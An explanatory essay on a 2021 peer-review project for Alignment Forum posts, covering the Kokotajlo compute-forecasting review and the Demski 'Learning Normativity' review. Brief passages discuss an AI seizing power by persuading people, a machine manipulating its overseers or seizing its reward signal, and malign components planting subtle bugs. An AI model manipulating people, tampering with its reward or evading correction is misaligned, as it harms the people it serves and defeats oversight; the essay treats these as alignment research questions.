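# The 2021 peer reviews of Alignment Forum posts by Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret

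## The project, its aims and how it looked for posts

In 2021 Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret tried to review posts on the Alignment Forum the way scientific journals review papers. The Alignment Forum is a public website where researchers discuss AI alignment, the problem of making powerful AI systems act in accordance with human values. They asked the forum's users for posts to review, then published two long reviews. One covered Daniel Kokotajlo's "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute", a thought experiment about what AI developers could do with a trillion times more computing power. The other covered Abram Demski's "Learning Normativity", which sets out a research programme on teaching machines the kind of correct behaviour that people mean by "should".

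### What a journal does, and what the forum had

When a researcher submits a paper to a journal, an editor sends it to a few other researchers who know the area. These reviewers, usually anonymous, look for mistakes, ask for changes and advise the editor whether to publish. Good reviewers help the author improve the paper. Other people learn that it has survived at least one critical reading, and readers short of time can start with papers that have. *An Alignment Journal*, the founders' announcement of a planned alignment journal, calls peer review "a crucial public good", presumably because most of the benefit goes to people who did none of the reviewing.

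The team behind LessWrong, an older discussion site, launched the Alignment Forum in October 2018 as a hub for technical alignment research. Habryka (2018) explained in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that every post and comment on the new site would also appear on LessWrong, and that forum members could promote good material from LessWrong to the forum. Readers on both sites vote on posts and comments, and the votes add up to a score called karma. LessWrong displays two karma scores, one that combines votes from both sites and one that counts only the votes of Alignment Forum members.

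By 2021 several hundred researchers had written about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments on the Alignment Forum, according to its *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021). Between 50 and 100 members could post without anyone checking the text first. Other people could publish on LessWrong and hope for promotion. From August 2021 they could also submit posts directly to the forum, where someone would accept or reject them within three days and explain any rejection in at least one sentence. That person had to decide whether a post belonged on the site, but did not have to work through its argument.

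The forum's team did not regard the lack of a journal as a gap. In the FAQ they listed "distributed rating of quality (i.e. 'peer review')" among a forum's advantages over journals and conferences, next to immediate publication. On this view, the votes are already peer review. The view has some merit, since a hundred readers may notice what two referees miss, but a karma score comes without reasons. An author whose post gets forty points can't tell whether voters checked the central step or just liked the topic. Comments do give reasons, but by the totals above, posts averaged only four or five each.

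### What the three reviewers wanted to find out

Shimi's call for posts, *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review*, went up on 16 February 2021. It opens by asking how to write a good and useful review of a technical post on the forum, and his answer is "I don't know." He complained that, like many people, he tended to comment on posts close to his own research or to note down his own ideas while reading. Such feedback depends on who is working on something similar and follows the commenter's interests more than the author's, so a post on an unfashionable question may get none. In his experience, good reviews in established fields can improve the research dramatically, lend it some prestige and help other people find their way around the field, though he added that you have to be lucky to get one.

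Shimi, Collman and Perret planned to review many posts in depth, ask authors and readers whether the reviews had been useful, and use the answers to work out how reviewing should be done in this field. Shimi hoped they would eventually know enough to write guidelines for an official review process on the forum. The project had no official standing. Members of the LessWrong team supported it, but in Shimi's words, "It's just the three of us trying out something." *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, the page that collects the reviews, describes the aim as getting a better idea of what peer review for AI alignment would look like.

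In the introduction to *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"* (2021), the reviewers broke this aim into three questions: how much easy feedback a person can produce just by reading with a reviewer's mindset, whether any alignment researcher can review any other's work, and which kinds of review are useful. The second question matters more here than in a large field like chemistry, where a journal editor can usually find a specialist. In 2021 alignment was small and its researchers disagreed about what the problem was, so for many posts the only true specialist may have been the author.

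### Who they were and who paid them

Shimi had finished a PhD in the theory of distributed computing in 2020 and was moving into alignment, working with Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Collman was an independent researcher working on AI safety via debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can tell which one is right. Perret, who posts on LessWrong as Gyrodiot, drafted the review of "Learning Normativity".

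The project had indirect support from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which paid for independent research on AI risk, among other things. EA Funds, its parent organisation, has since closed it and launched a Transformative AI Fund instead. The LTFF's *May 2021* report lists a grant of $60,000 to Shimi for a year of independent alignment research. Adam Gleave, the fund manager who wrote it up, praised Shimi's literature review on goal-directedness, the question of what it means for a system to pursue goals. He expected Shimi to produce more distillation, meaning clear summaries of existing work, and to try to formalise the concept. Gleave did not mention reviewing other people's posts, which is similar to distillation, although the fund dates the payout 2 April, about six weeks after the call for posts.

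Later in the year Shimi received another $17,355. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (*December 2021*) called it "slack money" because he was short of funds and they thought a top-up would make him more productive. When the call for posts went out, Collman already held a $25,000 grant for work on debate, which appears in the Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* report. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (*July 2021*) recorded a further $35,000 for him to research amplification, a family of approaches in which AI assistants extend what a human overseer can judge. In the write-up, Gleave credits Collman with finding a new problem in debate and does not mention reviews. The fund dates the $35,000 payout to October 2021.

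Perret is not on the May 2021 list of recipients, and there is no known public record of a grant to him that year. This is weak evidence that he received none, because the fund made some grants anonymously and, starting with the July report, let recipients opt out of public write-ups.

"LTFF-funded" can mean that the fund supported two of the three reviewers as independent researchers, who were free to spend some of their working time on reviews. Nothing in the write-ups suggests that the fund commissioned the reviews or judged them afterwards. Shimi said the project was unofficial, which suggests that the forum and the fund didn't arrange it together, even though Oliver Habryka, the lead developer of LessWrong, was also one of the fund's regular managers in 2021.

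### The call for posts

Shimi ruled out only forum posts that were clearly not research outputs, such as podcast transcripts or pointers to surveys. He welcomed posts about specific risks, timelines, alignment schemes and "deconfusion" (work that clears up a muddled concept). The three reviewers already had some candidates, but he admitted that these leaned towards what they were comfortable with, and he wanted other people to widen the range.

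He also asked why people were suggesting a post, and offered some reasons to choose from. The post might be one of the few on a very important question, very typical of alignment research, or very unlike most of it. Someone might have found it interesting but been unable to decide what to make of it. Or the person suggesting it might be its author and want feedback.

That last reason turned out to be the popular one. Seven answers came in, from five people, and all five put forward work of their own:

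- John Wentworth offered five of his own posts, on topics from the meaning of abstraction to the nature of human values.
- Charlie Steiner recommended a series on alignment and the brain by another researcher. He thought most of his own posts too speculative to recommend, then asked for comments on one that had never received any.
- The user Jsevillamol wanted a review of Vladimir Mikulik's "Utility != reward", so that people could learn how to write good distillations. He also offered a post, written with Pablo Moreno, about why quantum computing is not a promising route to alignment. Readers kept asking him why he thought that it was, and he wanted to know where the explanation had gone wrong.
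- Gordon Seidoh Worley answered three times. He suggested his summary of a paper he had published, his own research agenda, and a post about Stuart Armstrong's "no free lunch" result on learning human values, which he considered underappreciated.
- Kokotajlo began with his rebuttal of an argument by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. Many people still cited that argument with approval, he said, and he wanted a third perspective on whether it was as bad as he believed.

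The five who replied gave reasons that fit Shimi's diagnosis rather well, though they are a small sample and authors had an obvious motive to reply. Karma would not have helped with the problems they described. Steiner had received no feedback at all, Worley felt that readers had passed over his method, and Jsevillamol had readers who took away the opposite of his point.

### Which posts deserve a review?

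Wentworth's answer, which got the most votes of the seven, proposed a type of review that authors would request when they felt ready. He argued that much of what people post on the forum is exploratory, and that the community needs standards that tolerate half-finished ideas, because rough treatment by default would drive those ideas away. But sometimes an author is confident of a claim and wants other people to try hard to refute it, partly to show that it holds. Wentworth called this a "come at me bro" review. Readers would then treat a post that survived as more solid.

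He set himself quite a high standard. He claimed, among other things, that any alignment scheme that relies on humans to use an AI safely, or to ask it the right questions, is either very limited or unsafe. Reviewers could also do more than check proofs. "This frame is wrong" and "this seems true but not useful" would both count as valid objections.

Shimi replied that he had something similar in mind for the forum, a review that researchers could request for more polished work, with a tag to show that the post had been through peer review, "for prestige and reference". Wentworth wanted to credit posts that survive an attack, but Shimi's tag could also go on a post that reviewers had found badly flawed, unless someone decided what counts as passing. Neither of them proposed a rule for that.

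Kokotajlo suggested sorting all the forum's posts by karma and reviewing those at the top. Karma presumably tracks how much people like a post, so a flaw in a popular one does more damage. This is a sensible way to use scarce reviewing time if the aim is to protect readers from error, and karma would then be a way to choose posts for review rather than a substitute for it. However, it would do little for Steiner's neglected post, and it would subject authors to a review they had not requested.

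In practice the reviewers chose authors who wanted a review. After his first suggestion, Kokotajlo added "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute", which had received less feedback than he expected. He considered it his most important post on AI timelines. Shimi asked which of the two mattered more if they could review only one. Kokotajlo picked the compute post because it had more bearing on people's decisions, even though it was "more of a fuzzy thing, not crunchy logic" and he had at first thought it less suitable for a project on technical posts. When the review appeared, he thanked the reviewers and said he was honoured by their choice.

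It is less clear how the reviewers came to choose "Learning Normativity", because nobody suggested it in the seven public answers. A reader later asked whether they sought permission from authors, since academic review is usually private and a public one might put some people off writing. One of the three reviewers answered that peer review should not be private, and that anyone who publishes on an open research forum would value a thoughtful review. He agreed that they should make a habit of notifying authors first, and said they had more or less done so for the first two reviews by asking people what they wanted reviewed. So Demski probably chose the post himself, in a private conversation. If so, both authors volunteered, and their reactions are weak evidence of how an author who never asked for a review would take one.

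### The template

Both reviews follow the same plan. The reviewers first summarize the post, then identify the hypotheses it rests on and ask whether it achieves its own aims. Next they ask how relevant the work is to the field, and finally where it fits among the kinds of work that alignment researchers do.

For that last step they used a scheme from another of Shimi's posts, "Epistemological Framing for AI Alignment Research", which divides the field into three categories by research question. The first covers which kinds of AI people are likely to build, and therefore what there will be to align. The second covers what it would mean for such an AI to be well-behaved, and the third covers how to make it well-behaved. A single post can fit more than one category. In his review of "Learning Normativity" (2021), Perret placed Demski's work squarely in the second, but thought that its closing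 technical section might belong in the third.

Each review names all three reviewers, but one of them drafted it and the other two approved the text. Perret warned at the top of his review that his perspective would probably bias the content, even with Shimi and Collman's approval.

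## Testing an argument: the review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"

Shimi drafted the first review, which appeared on 28 March 2021. Kokotajlo's post disputes someone else's forecast, and much of the trouble that followed came from readers who didn't know that forecast well.

### Cotra's forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, shared a draft report on when to expect transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. She treated this mainly as a question about computing power, or compute. Researchers measure the compute used to train an AI system in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, a leading language model of the time, took about 10²³ FLOP.

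Cotra asked how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative system using only the ideas available in 2020. Nobody knew, so she spread her probability over a wide range, guided by several comparisons with biology. One starts from the human brain. As Scott Alexander explained in *Biological Anchors*, his guide to the report, a model of roughly that size would need about 10³⁰ FLOP multiplied by its "horizon", the time it takes to find out whether an action worked. The horizon might be a second for a slot machine and ten years for a new company, so it can change the estimate by more than eight orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Another comparison starts from evolution, which she thought would take about 10⁴¹ FLOP to rerun. The median of her distribution was roughly 10³⁵ FLOP, which is a trillion times the compute used to train GPT-3, or +12 OOMs.

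Ajeya Cotra then estimated how fast compute would get cheaper, how much more developers would spend on it, and how quickly better ideas would reduce the amount required. Together, these estimates gave a median date for TAI of around 2050. She warned in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post announcing the report, that the particular numbers were "very much in flux".

### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo described himself in the post as a philosopher and not an AI scientist. Lawfare now introduces him as a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project. Before writing the post, he had read Cotra's report many times and written up his disagreements with it. Most of them barely affected the predicted date of transformative AI. The one that mattered most was about how much compute transformative AI would need, so he wrote only about that.

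In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Kokotajlo imagined that a "Compute Fairy" visits Earth in 2016 and makes every computer a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. He asked what AI developers could build over the next five years, and how likely they would be to reach transformative AI (TAI) by the end of 2020. The second answer is meant to equal the probability that 10³⁵ FLOP is enough for TAI with 2020's ideas. Cotra's median implies 50%. Kokotajlo's reasoning alone would have given 99%, but he lowered his answer to 90% out of caution and respect for people who disagreed.

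He supported this with five imagined systems. One of them, OmegaStar, is a giant version of AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained with about 10²³ FLOP to play the strategy game StarCraft. Kokotajlo makes it ten million times larger, about the size of a human brain, and estimates that it would match AlphaStar at StarCraft after at most 10³⁰ FLOP of training. He then gives it as much practice on each of the 30,000 games in the Steam online store as AlphaStar had on StarCraft, hoping that it will learn skills that transfer between games. By his count, this uses only about a tenth of the compute budget. OmegaStar uses the rest to learn to predict text, images and video from the whole internet, and to talk to billions of people as a chatbot.

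The other four are:

- Amp(GPT-7), a language model with almost a million times as many parameters as GPT-3. Copies of it split up tasks and delegate the parts to each other, and an evolutionary search picks the arrangements that work best.
- Crystal Nights, a rerun of evolution in a simulated world. The budget is a million times too small for Cotra's estimate, so the designers take shortcuts, such as breeding creatures for intelligence.
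- Skunkworks, a system that designs machines and tests them in very detailed simulations.
- Neuromorph, a simulated brain based on a scan. The developers fill in the missing details at random, then search for variations that learn.

The argument from there to shorter timelines goes like this:

1. Cotra gives a 50% probability that 10³⁵ FLOP or less is enough.
2. Five quite different projects all look likely to produce TAI with that much compute, so the probability should be higher, say 80%.
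3. The extra 30 points must come from amounts above 10³⁵ FLOP and go to amounts below it.
4. Some of those points go to amounts that developers could reach fairly soon.
5. So TAI should come sooner. With 80% in place of 50%, Kokotajlo put the median at about 2040.

The fourth step depends on how the 30 points are divided. Kokotajlo addressed this with the phrase "all else equal", by which he meant that the distribution below 10³⁵ FLOP keeps the shape Cotra gave it. Every amount in that range then becomes 1.6 times as likely. For example, a 20% probability for the first six OOMs would become 32%.

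### What the reviewers found

All three reviewers found the scenarios worrying. They agreed that anyone who took the scenarios seriously should move probability from above the +12 mark to somewhere nearer it, so they judged that the post succeeded on its own terms. They complained that too much of the support for the scenarios was in works that Kokotajlo had linked to but not summarized.

They gave two examples in *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"*. One of them remembered that people had hand-designed the reward signal that AlphaStar learned from, which would make it very laborious to train OmegaStar on 30,000 games. They checked and found that AlphaStar had learned from records of human games, which removes at least part of the problem. Readers of the post would have had to look this up too. They also asked why Kokotajlo had stopped at GPT-7 instead of going on to GPT-8 or GPT-9.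 A bigger model might not help with a task on which GPT-3 had not improved much. Kokotajlo was relying on tasks where GPT models had already made large gains, but readers could only learn this by working through an extrapolation he had cited.

These are good, ordinary referee's comments. An author can act on them in an afternoon.

The reviewers' larger objection was about the post's relevance. They thought it rested on one big hypothesis, that developers could get +12 OOMs of compute within a short time, and they could find no defence of this. A quick look at Cotra's report gave them the impression that nearly all the hardware progress she forecast required breakthroughs in technologies that didn't yet work or couldn't yet scale. They found it odd to rely on breakthroughs in hardware while arguing that software needed none. Kokotajlo had also edited the post to give his developers a trillion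 times more bandwidth, which in reality grows much more slowly than compute. The reviewers warned that if the hypothesis failed, the post might even lengthen people's timelines, since the most convincing routes to TAI would need more compute than anyone would have soon.

The reviewers acknowledged that none of them had studied Cotra's report in detail, and in a note marked as very important they said it might well answer their objections. They also disagreed about the post's purpose. Shimi read it as a claim about which kind of AI people will build, while Collman and Perret thought it looked more like a warning to people who expect TAI to need better algorithms.

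### "By" and "at"

Kokotajlo rejected the main objection outright. In the comments under the review, he wrote that he had not assumed +12 OOMs would arrive soon: "I don't even believe it!" He used the trillion-fold increase to find out what people believed about smaller ones. If +12 OOMs would very probably be enough, he argued, then +6 is more likely to be enough than it would otherwise be, and developers might get near +6.

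Shimi, speaking for himself, reread the post and found that he had misread "by" as "at" where Kokotajlo wrote that most of the probability should lie "by the 10^35 mark". But he kept a version of the objection. The scenarios all used roughly +12 OOMs, so they gave him a reason to put more probability near +12, but he saw no reason in them to change his mind about +6. He argued that, similarly, a plan for making something with a trillion dollars wouldn't persuade anyone that a million might be enough.

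Kokotajlo answered with an analogy in which you hear that someone is building a bridge nearby, and you have no idea whether it will take a hundred tons of steel or a billion. Then you learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons. You rule out the enormous amounts, and rather than moving all of their probability to the largest amount left, you become more confident in every amount that remains, including a hundred tons.

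Shimi agreed that updating works this way, but pointed out that scaling up existing methods is only one possible route to TAI. Because +12 OOMs was so far away, a reader could accept Kokotajlo's estimate of what scaling required and still expect another route to produce TAI first.

He also asked why Kokotajlo hadn't written about +6 instead. Kokotajlo admitted that the choice looked suspicious, since an author with a good argument for +6 would presumably have used it, but said he had good reasons. He later told a different reviewer that he was uneasy about publishing ideas for building very powerful AI, and that ideas needing +12 were further from anything people could try. He thought he could have made much the same point with +6, though not with +3.

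### Two coins

Collman had a more technical objection to the bridge. Renormalising, which means ruling out some possibilities and scaling up the rest in proportion, is not always correct, and he made up a small game to show why.

Someone tosses two fair coins. You score 1 if the first coin is heads, 2 if the first is tails and the second is heads, and 3 if both are tails. Before you look, the probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25%. Now you see only the second coin, and it is heads. A score of 3 is impossible, and you still know nothing about the first coin, so scores of 1 and 2 each have a probability of 50%. Scaling up the remaining probabilities, by dividing 50 and 25 by 75, would wrongly give about 67% for a score of 1 and 33% for a score of 2.

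The mistake is easy to see with the four equally likely outcomes written out:

| First coin | Second coin | Score | After you see that the second coin is heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 1 | Possible |
| Heads | Tails | 1 | Impossible |
| Tails | Heads | 2 | Possible |
| Tails | Tails | 3 | Impossible |

Seeing heads rules out a score of 3 and half of the ways to score 1, but none of the ways to score 2. So all 25 points that were on 3 go to 2.

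The general rule is Bayes' theorem. Write Tₖ for the hypothesis that TAI needs k extra OOMs, and e for the new evidence. Then

P(Tₖ | e) = P(Tₖ) × P(e | Tₖ) / P(e).

Scaling everything up in proportion is correct only if P(e | Tₖ), the probability of seeing this evidence if k is the true amount, is the same for every k that hasn't been ruled out. In the coin game, this probability is 50% for a score of 1 and 100% for a score of 2.

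Kokotajlo replied that this was still a matter of ruling out possibilities and scaling up the rest, once you count the two ways to score 1 separately. For the example to apply to his post, the scenarios would have to count against some of the ways a small amount of compute could be enough. He didn't see how they could, because he had written nothing about small amounts.

I think this is where they talked past each other for a while, because evidence can "say nothing" about a hypothesis in two ways.

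It can leave the hypothesis exactly as probable as before, as the second coin does with a score of 1. Or it can leave the hypothesis as probable as before relative to its surviving rivals, so that the hypothesis becomes more probable when other rivals are ruled out. Kokotajlo meant the relative sense, and Collman the absolute one.

Collman had a reason to think that TAI was like the coin game. By his off-the-cuff estimate, perhaps 80% of his probability for amounts below +4 OOMs came from the chance that techniques would combine in some surprising and powerful way. Kokotajlo's scenarios were straightforward enlargements of existing projects, so he learned little from them about such surprises. His credence in the low amounts had risen "only very slightly".

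Kokotajlo then made a better argument, that the case for +12 would be only slightly less convincing for +11, and slightly less again for +10. A reader who accepts it should therefore also move some probability from the amounts just below +12 to the low ones. Collman entirely agreed, and explained that he had been assuming readers who didn't see it that way. He still expected that, for some people, +5 to +8 would gain proportionately more than +1 to +4.

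### How sharp a peak is reasonable?

Kokotajlo had another argument that didn't depend on how anyone updates. If you give 80% to +12 OOMs being enough but only 20% to +6, then 60% of your probability is between +7 and +12. He drew a distribution like this, trying to be as fair as he could to someone who really didn't want to believe in short timelines, and thought it looked silly. Given how little anyone knew about AI, he saw no good reason to be so much more confident in +11 than in +13. Even this distribution implied about a 20% chance of TAI by 2030.

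Shimi's defence, which he said might be completely wrong, was that if a trillion times more compute isn't enough, something about reaching TAI by scaling is fundamentally difficult, and one more factor of ten is unlikely to help. That is a fair reason for the probability to drop after +12, but not for putting more probability on +11 than on +5.

The argument is weaker than it sounds, though, given Kokotajlo's numbers. He suggested that someone with 80% by +12 should have at least 50% by +9 and 25% by +6, but 25% is only five points more than in the distribution he had called silly. He himself thought the first six OOMs deserved about as much probability as the next six. That view needed further reasons, which he said he had but hadn't included in the post.

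The exchange stopped without agreement on the numbers. Collman thought the right answer for low amounts lay between scaling up in full and not changing at all, but he wasn't sure where. Kokotajlo conceded that readers know something about how the evidence bears on different amounts, but he still expected the low amounts to gain the most for most readers. He said they were arguing in circles and suggested a call.

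Kokotajlo was right about the reviewers' main objection. They attacked a premise that wasn't his, and their points about hardware and bandwidth fail for the same reason. Collman was right that the step from +12 to +6 needs an argument, which the post didn't contain. Kokotajlo's additions in the comments make it fairly plausible that timelines should shorten somewhat, but the ten-year shift depends on keeping the shape of Cotra's distribution, and he never showed that readers should keep it.

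Hardly any of this was about whether the five systems would work, which was the debate Kokotajlo had hoped to start. Sammy Martin took it up later in the same comments, arguing that an AI able to seize power would have to plan over billions of steps in a world far more complicated than StarCraft, which would add several OOMs to OmegaStar's requirements. Kokotajlo replied that practice on many shorter games would provide much of the skill needed for long-range planning, and that an AI could gain power by persuading people, as politicians and chief executives do, without controlling any robots. Martin still thought there was a strong case for "something crazy happening by 2030", and a weaker one for an AI takeover by then.

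Expert forecasts have since moved towards Kokotajlo's. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander put current opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s. He attributed Cotra's late date mostly to her underestimate of algorithmic progress, which she had put at about 30% a year when it was closer to 200%. Kokotajlo had attacked a different part of her model, although *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), a reply to Alexander, argues that she also got the compute requirement seriously wrong.

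### The misreading comes back

After the review, Kokotajlo talked with Shimi and wrote a document he called the "Master Argument". It explains Cotra's model and then why putting 80% of the probability below +12 OOMs leads to much shorter timelines than putting 50% there. His main reason was that nobody sensible would put all of the extra 30 percentage points between +6 and +12. He later said he should have included more of this in the original post.

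The review kept its original wording, and the correction is in the comments below it. In January 2023 Raymond Arnold, a member of the LessWrong team, highlighted the review in a post about prizes for reviews. He recommended reading it in full and quoted some of its notes on the details, including the passage about hidden hardware breakthroughs.

Kokotajlo was dismayed. He wrote that he was happy for the reviewers to get money, but they had missed the point, and now their version had apparently helped someone else to understand his post. He had said at the top that his main aim was to focus the debate on one question, and that the +12 OOMs were "a hypothetical, involving magic!" He thought he had been very clear and wondered what he had done wrong. His complaint was a little hard on the reviewers, whose conclusion credited him with pinning down a crux of the timelines debate, but he was right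 about the passage Arnold had quoted.

Arnold agreed that the reviewers' description of the premise wasn't fair. He said that ideally he would have read more of the exchange between Kokotajlo and Shimi and taken it into account. He had mostly valued the review for digging into the details of the scenarios, and said that recommending a review didn't mean he endorsed everything in it.

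## Reviewing a research agenda: the review of "Learning Normativity"

A research agenda sets out problems for later work instead of reporting a result, so it isn't obvious what a reviewer could check. The reviewers had discussed this under the call for posts, after Gordon Seidoh Worley suggested his own agenda. Shimi wanted to go through the field's agendas because each gives a different view of alignment, but he suspected that the "reviewable" part was the underlying research. Collman saw no good reason to exclude agendas. He thought early feedback on one could be an efficient use of a reviewer's time, especially where its author relies on specific assumptions and arguments. But he worried that reviews would push people towards research directions that are "clear and simply justified", since a promising idea may not be so at first.

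### What Demski wanted machines to learn

Demski's *Learning Normativity* (2020) uses language learning as its main example. Children hear many mistakes but still learn to tell them from correct speech. Teachers know some rules, but the rules have exceptions, and most children are fluent before anyone teaches them grammar. Native speakers can usually, but not always, tell whether a sentence is correct. Every source of information about correct usage is somewhat unreliable, yet nearly everyone learns the language. Demski wanted AI systems to learn what people mean by "should" in a similar way.

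Machine learning researchers normally judge a system against a gold standard, such as a set of labels that they treat as the truth. Demski assumed that no such standard exists. Researchers already had ways to give a machine uncertain feedback, for instance by labelling a picture as 90% likely to show a cat. He also wanted the machine to be able to reinterpret feedback later. It might learn that its teacher gives worse feedback right before lunch, or that people sometimes use "weird" to mean "unusual" and sometimes to mean "bad".

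This leads to a regress. Suppose programmers can't write down human values. They can have a machine learn them, but then they must specify how it should learn, and a mistake there could lead it to manipulate people. They can have it learn how to learn, but that needs a specification too, and so on. Demski thought each step gained something, because people can give useful guidance at every level even if they can't give perfect guidance at any. He proposed collapsing all the levels into one learner that applies what it learns at one level to the others. Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, is a good starting rule at almost every level, though he didn't think it would be enough.

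Demski also wanted people to be able to correct how a system thinks, which he called process-level feedback. He explained why the obvious method, deleting hypotheses that look malign, is too weak. If a person deletes one from a system that assigns probabilities to hypotheses, the system scales up the probabilities of all the others, including close relatives of the deleted one, without learning what was wrong with it. A separate component could learn to spot bad hypotheses, but Demski wanted no part of the system to be exempt from correction, so people would have to be able to correct that component's thinking as well.

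### Quantilizers all the way up

Demski feared that these requirements would look impossible, so he sketched a design made of quantilizers that might meet some of them. An ordinary optimizer picks the option with the highest score, and if the score is slightly wrong, that option may be one that exploits the error. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure when people optimize for it. A quantilizer starts from a source of options that are rarely catastrophic, such as the things a human might do, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top few percent.

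If a fraction p of the options in the source are catastrophic, and the quantilizer picks from the top fraction q, the chance of a catastrophe is at most p/q. For example, if one option in 100,000 is catastrophic and the quantilizer picks from the top tenth, the chance is at most one in 10,000, even if every catastrophic option scores near the top.

A quantilizer therefore needs a score, a safe source and a setting for how selective to be. People could get any of these wrong, so in Demski's recursive version other quantilizers choose them, using inputs chosen by further quantilizers. Each quantilizer produces a package containing a score, a safe source, a setting and an output, such as a plan. With enough layers, adding another should not change the mix of packages. The user then draws a package from that mix and takes the plan.

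People could correct this system at any level. If they mark a plan as bad, every package that contains it becomes less likely, and so do the starting mixes that tend to produce such packages. The scores can also depend on the code of other packages, so people could teach the system to reject suspicious reasoning.

Demski assessed the design against nine requirements and thought it did well on several, but he found two serious problems. The first is that the system translates each piece of feedback into a change that is "fixed forever", so it can't decide later that the feedback meant something else. The second is that malign packages in the starting mix could choose innocent-looking successors with subtle bugs and then disappear. Correcting the final mix wouldn't help, because the malign packages would no longer be in it.

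### Does language have a single correct use?

Perret's review appeared on 6 June 2021, almost seven months after the agenda. His most detailed criticism was of the language example. He argued that language has no single correct use, because people use it for many tasks with different and often conflicting norms. Journalists have standards for handling facts that don't bind novelists, and what readers will believe in a story depends on the genre. A machine might surpass humans at grammar, but compelling writing takes more than following grammar more strictly. For Perret, superhuman performance would mean ranking above humans at many separate tasks rather than getting closer to one ideal.

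Demski had not really claimed that there was one ideal. He wrote in *Learning Normativity* that there is a right and a wrong way to use a language "to some degree", and that norms come from "a complex negotiation between humans". He most wanted to convey that "nothing is ever 100%". In the comments, he agreed with a reader who proposed that the target was to design a mechanism that nobody could expect to improve on, rather than to get normativity "correct". Another reader wondered whether rules would work better if language stopped changing. Demski thought the problem would remain even if English stopped changing that day, but added that people's considered view of correct usage would probably allow language to adapt.

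Perret still had some grounds for his reading. Demski wrote that correct grammar could differ from the known rules, from any set of texts and even slightly from what people judge to be correct, which makes correctness sound like a fact to be discovered. Demski also saw a "fairly clear notion of superhuman performance" in writing, which included immaculate spelling, exciting prose, compelling arguments and accurate knowledge. People can disagree about how to trade these off, so it was fair to ask Demski to clarify whether all of this belonged under one norm.

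Perret went too far in the other direction when he wrote that rules for correct usage "do not exist". He called the attempt to establish them prescription, which usually has a social or political aim. But the linguists in Demski's example are trying to describe rules that speakers already follow without being able to state them. English speakers say "big red ball", not "red big ball", and hardly any learned this from a teacher.

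Who was right matters little, because the regress arises even if language has no single norm. If language were split into a hundred tasks, there would still be no perfectly reliable feedback for any of them. Perret more or less accepted this. He said the example distracted from valid concerns about uncertain feedback, and he pointed to a DeepMind paper on language agents as a possible source of better examples.

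### Definitions, quantilizers and the case for safety

Perret also complained that Demski had not tried to define "feedback" or "process", and that the concept of learning needed a lot of clarification before anyone added layers of feedback. This is about half right. Demski did write that for a learner with probabilities over hypotheses, process-level feedback means direct feedback about those hypotheses, and he defined learning for his quantilizers in a sentence that Perret quoted. But he gave no general definition, and he presented the question of what it means to learn in this setting as the problem to solve. It seems unfair to fault an agenda for leaving its main question open, although readers do need to know what counts as feedback before they can judge an answer.

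Perret thought the quantilizer section was too technical for the rest of the post. He would have moved it to a second post and kept only a short statement of how well the design met the requirements. He was probably right, since one early commenter had agreed with everything up to the recursive quantilizers but didn't understand those well enough to have an opinion.

On whether the agenda offered anything new, Perret compared it with the approaches from which Demski had distinguished it:

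- Imitation learning copies what people do, including their mistakes. Perret thought Demski had clearly shown that this isn't enough to learn norms.
- Approval-directed learning has a system do what its overseer would approve of. Perret saw this as a single level of feedback, whereas Demski's learner would also take feedback about the approval. He said the same of following rules.
- Value learning tries to work out what people want. Perret thought that norms were a different kind of thing, and cited the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, who had described norms as expressing what not to do.

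Shah's distinction doesn't fit Demski's agenda very well. Demski's norms also cover what to do, including how to reason and how to write well. He separated norms from values because people negotiate norms, so they needn't result from maximizing anything.

Perret's most important criticism, only a few lines long, was that Demski had argued that his requirements pointed at something useful, but not that safety depended on them, so a reader could dismiss them as "nice to have". *Learning Normativity* mostly bears this out. Demski suggested that learning from human judgement might get a machine "99% of the way", and said that whether this was good enough for safety was a separate question.

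Demski did make one argument about safety. He argued that people can't stop a machine from manipulating them, or from seizing control of its own reward signal, just by correcting its outputs, so they need to correct its reasoning too. When a commenter asked whether this was an established result, Demski replied that he had expected to find a citation but hadn't. He reasoned that a machine trained on rewards predicts best if it models reward as coming from the physical button that delivers it, whereas its designers want it to see reward as coming from human values. Perret didn't discuss this argument, which is odd because he asked in his review why the requirements mattered.

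He did note that Demski had made the missing case in a later post, presumably *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021). Demski opens that post by admitting that he hadn't been very satisfied with his explanation of why the requirements were important, so he had found the main weakness himself before the review came out. Demski sensed that the requirements were more than "a grab-bag of cool stuff", and offered four short accounts of how they fit together.

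### An agenda need not solve its problems

Demski had suggested three ways out of the regress, and Perret found none of them satisfying. A machine could learn what people really mean by their feedback, but this only restates the problem, since no feedback about meaning is fully reliable either. A single learner for all the levels would need feedback on how it applied principles like Occam's razor. The useful information across all the levels would also have to be finite, or higher levels would keep supplying more relevant feedback. A system that accepts feedback about its own reasoning would depend heavily on its starting assumptions, and two such systems might reach different conclusions about the same norms.

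He then wrote that the methods "don't have to be" satisfying, because the post is an agenda that sets out and motivates open problems. He called it thought-provoking and was "quite hopeful" that the work would lead to interesting results.

This verdict is reasonable but a little lenient. An agenda doesn't have to solve its problems, but Demski is betting that someone can. If higher levels kept supplying more important feedback, a single learner could never catch up, and the plan to collapse the levels would fail. Perret had found a condition on which much of the programme depends, but he didn't ask Demski to defend it.

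### What Demski did next

Demski is not known to have replied to the review in public, though he may have answered the reviewers privately. No comments appear under it on the Alignment Forum or LessWrong. It received 37 points on LessWrong, while the first review received 65 points and 21 comments.

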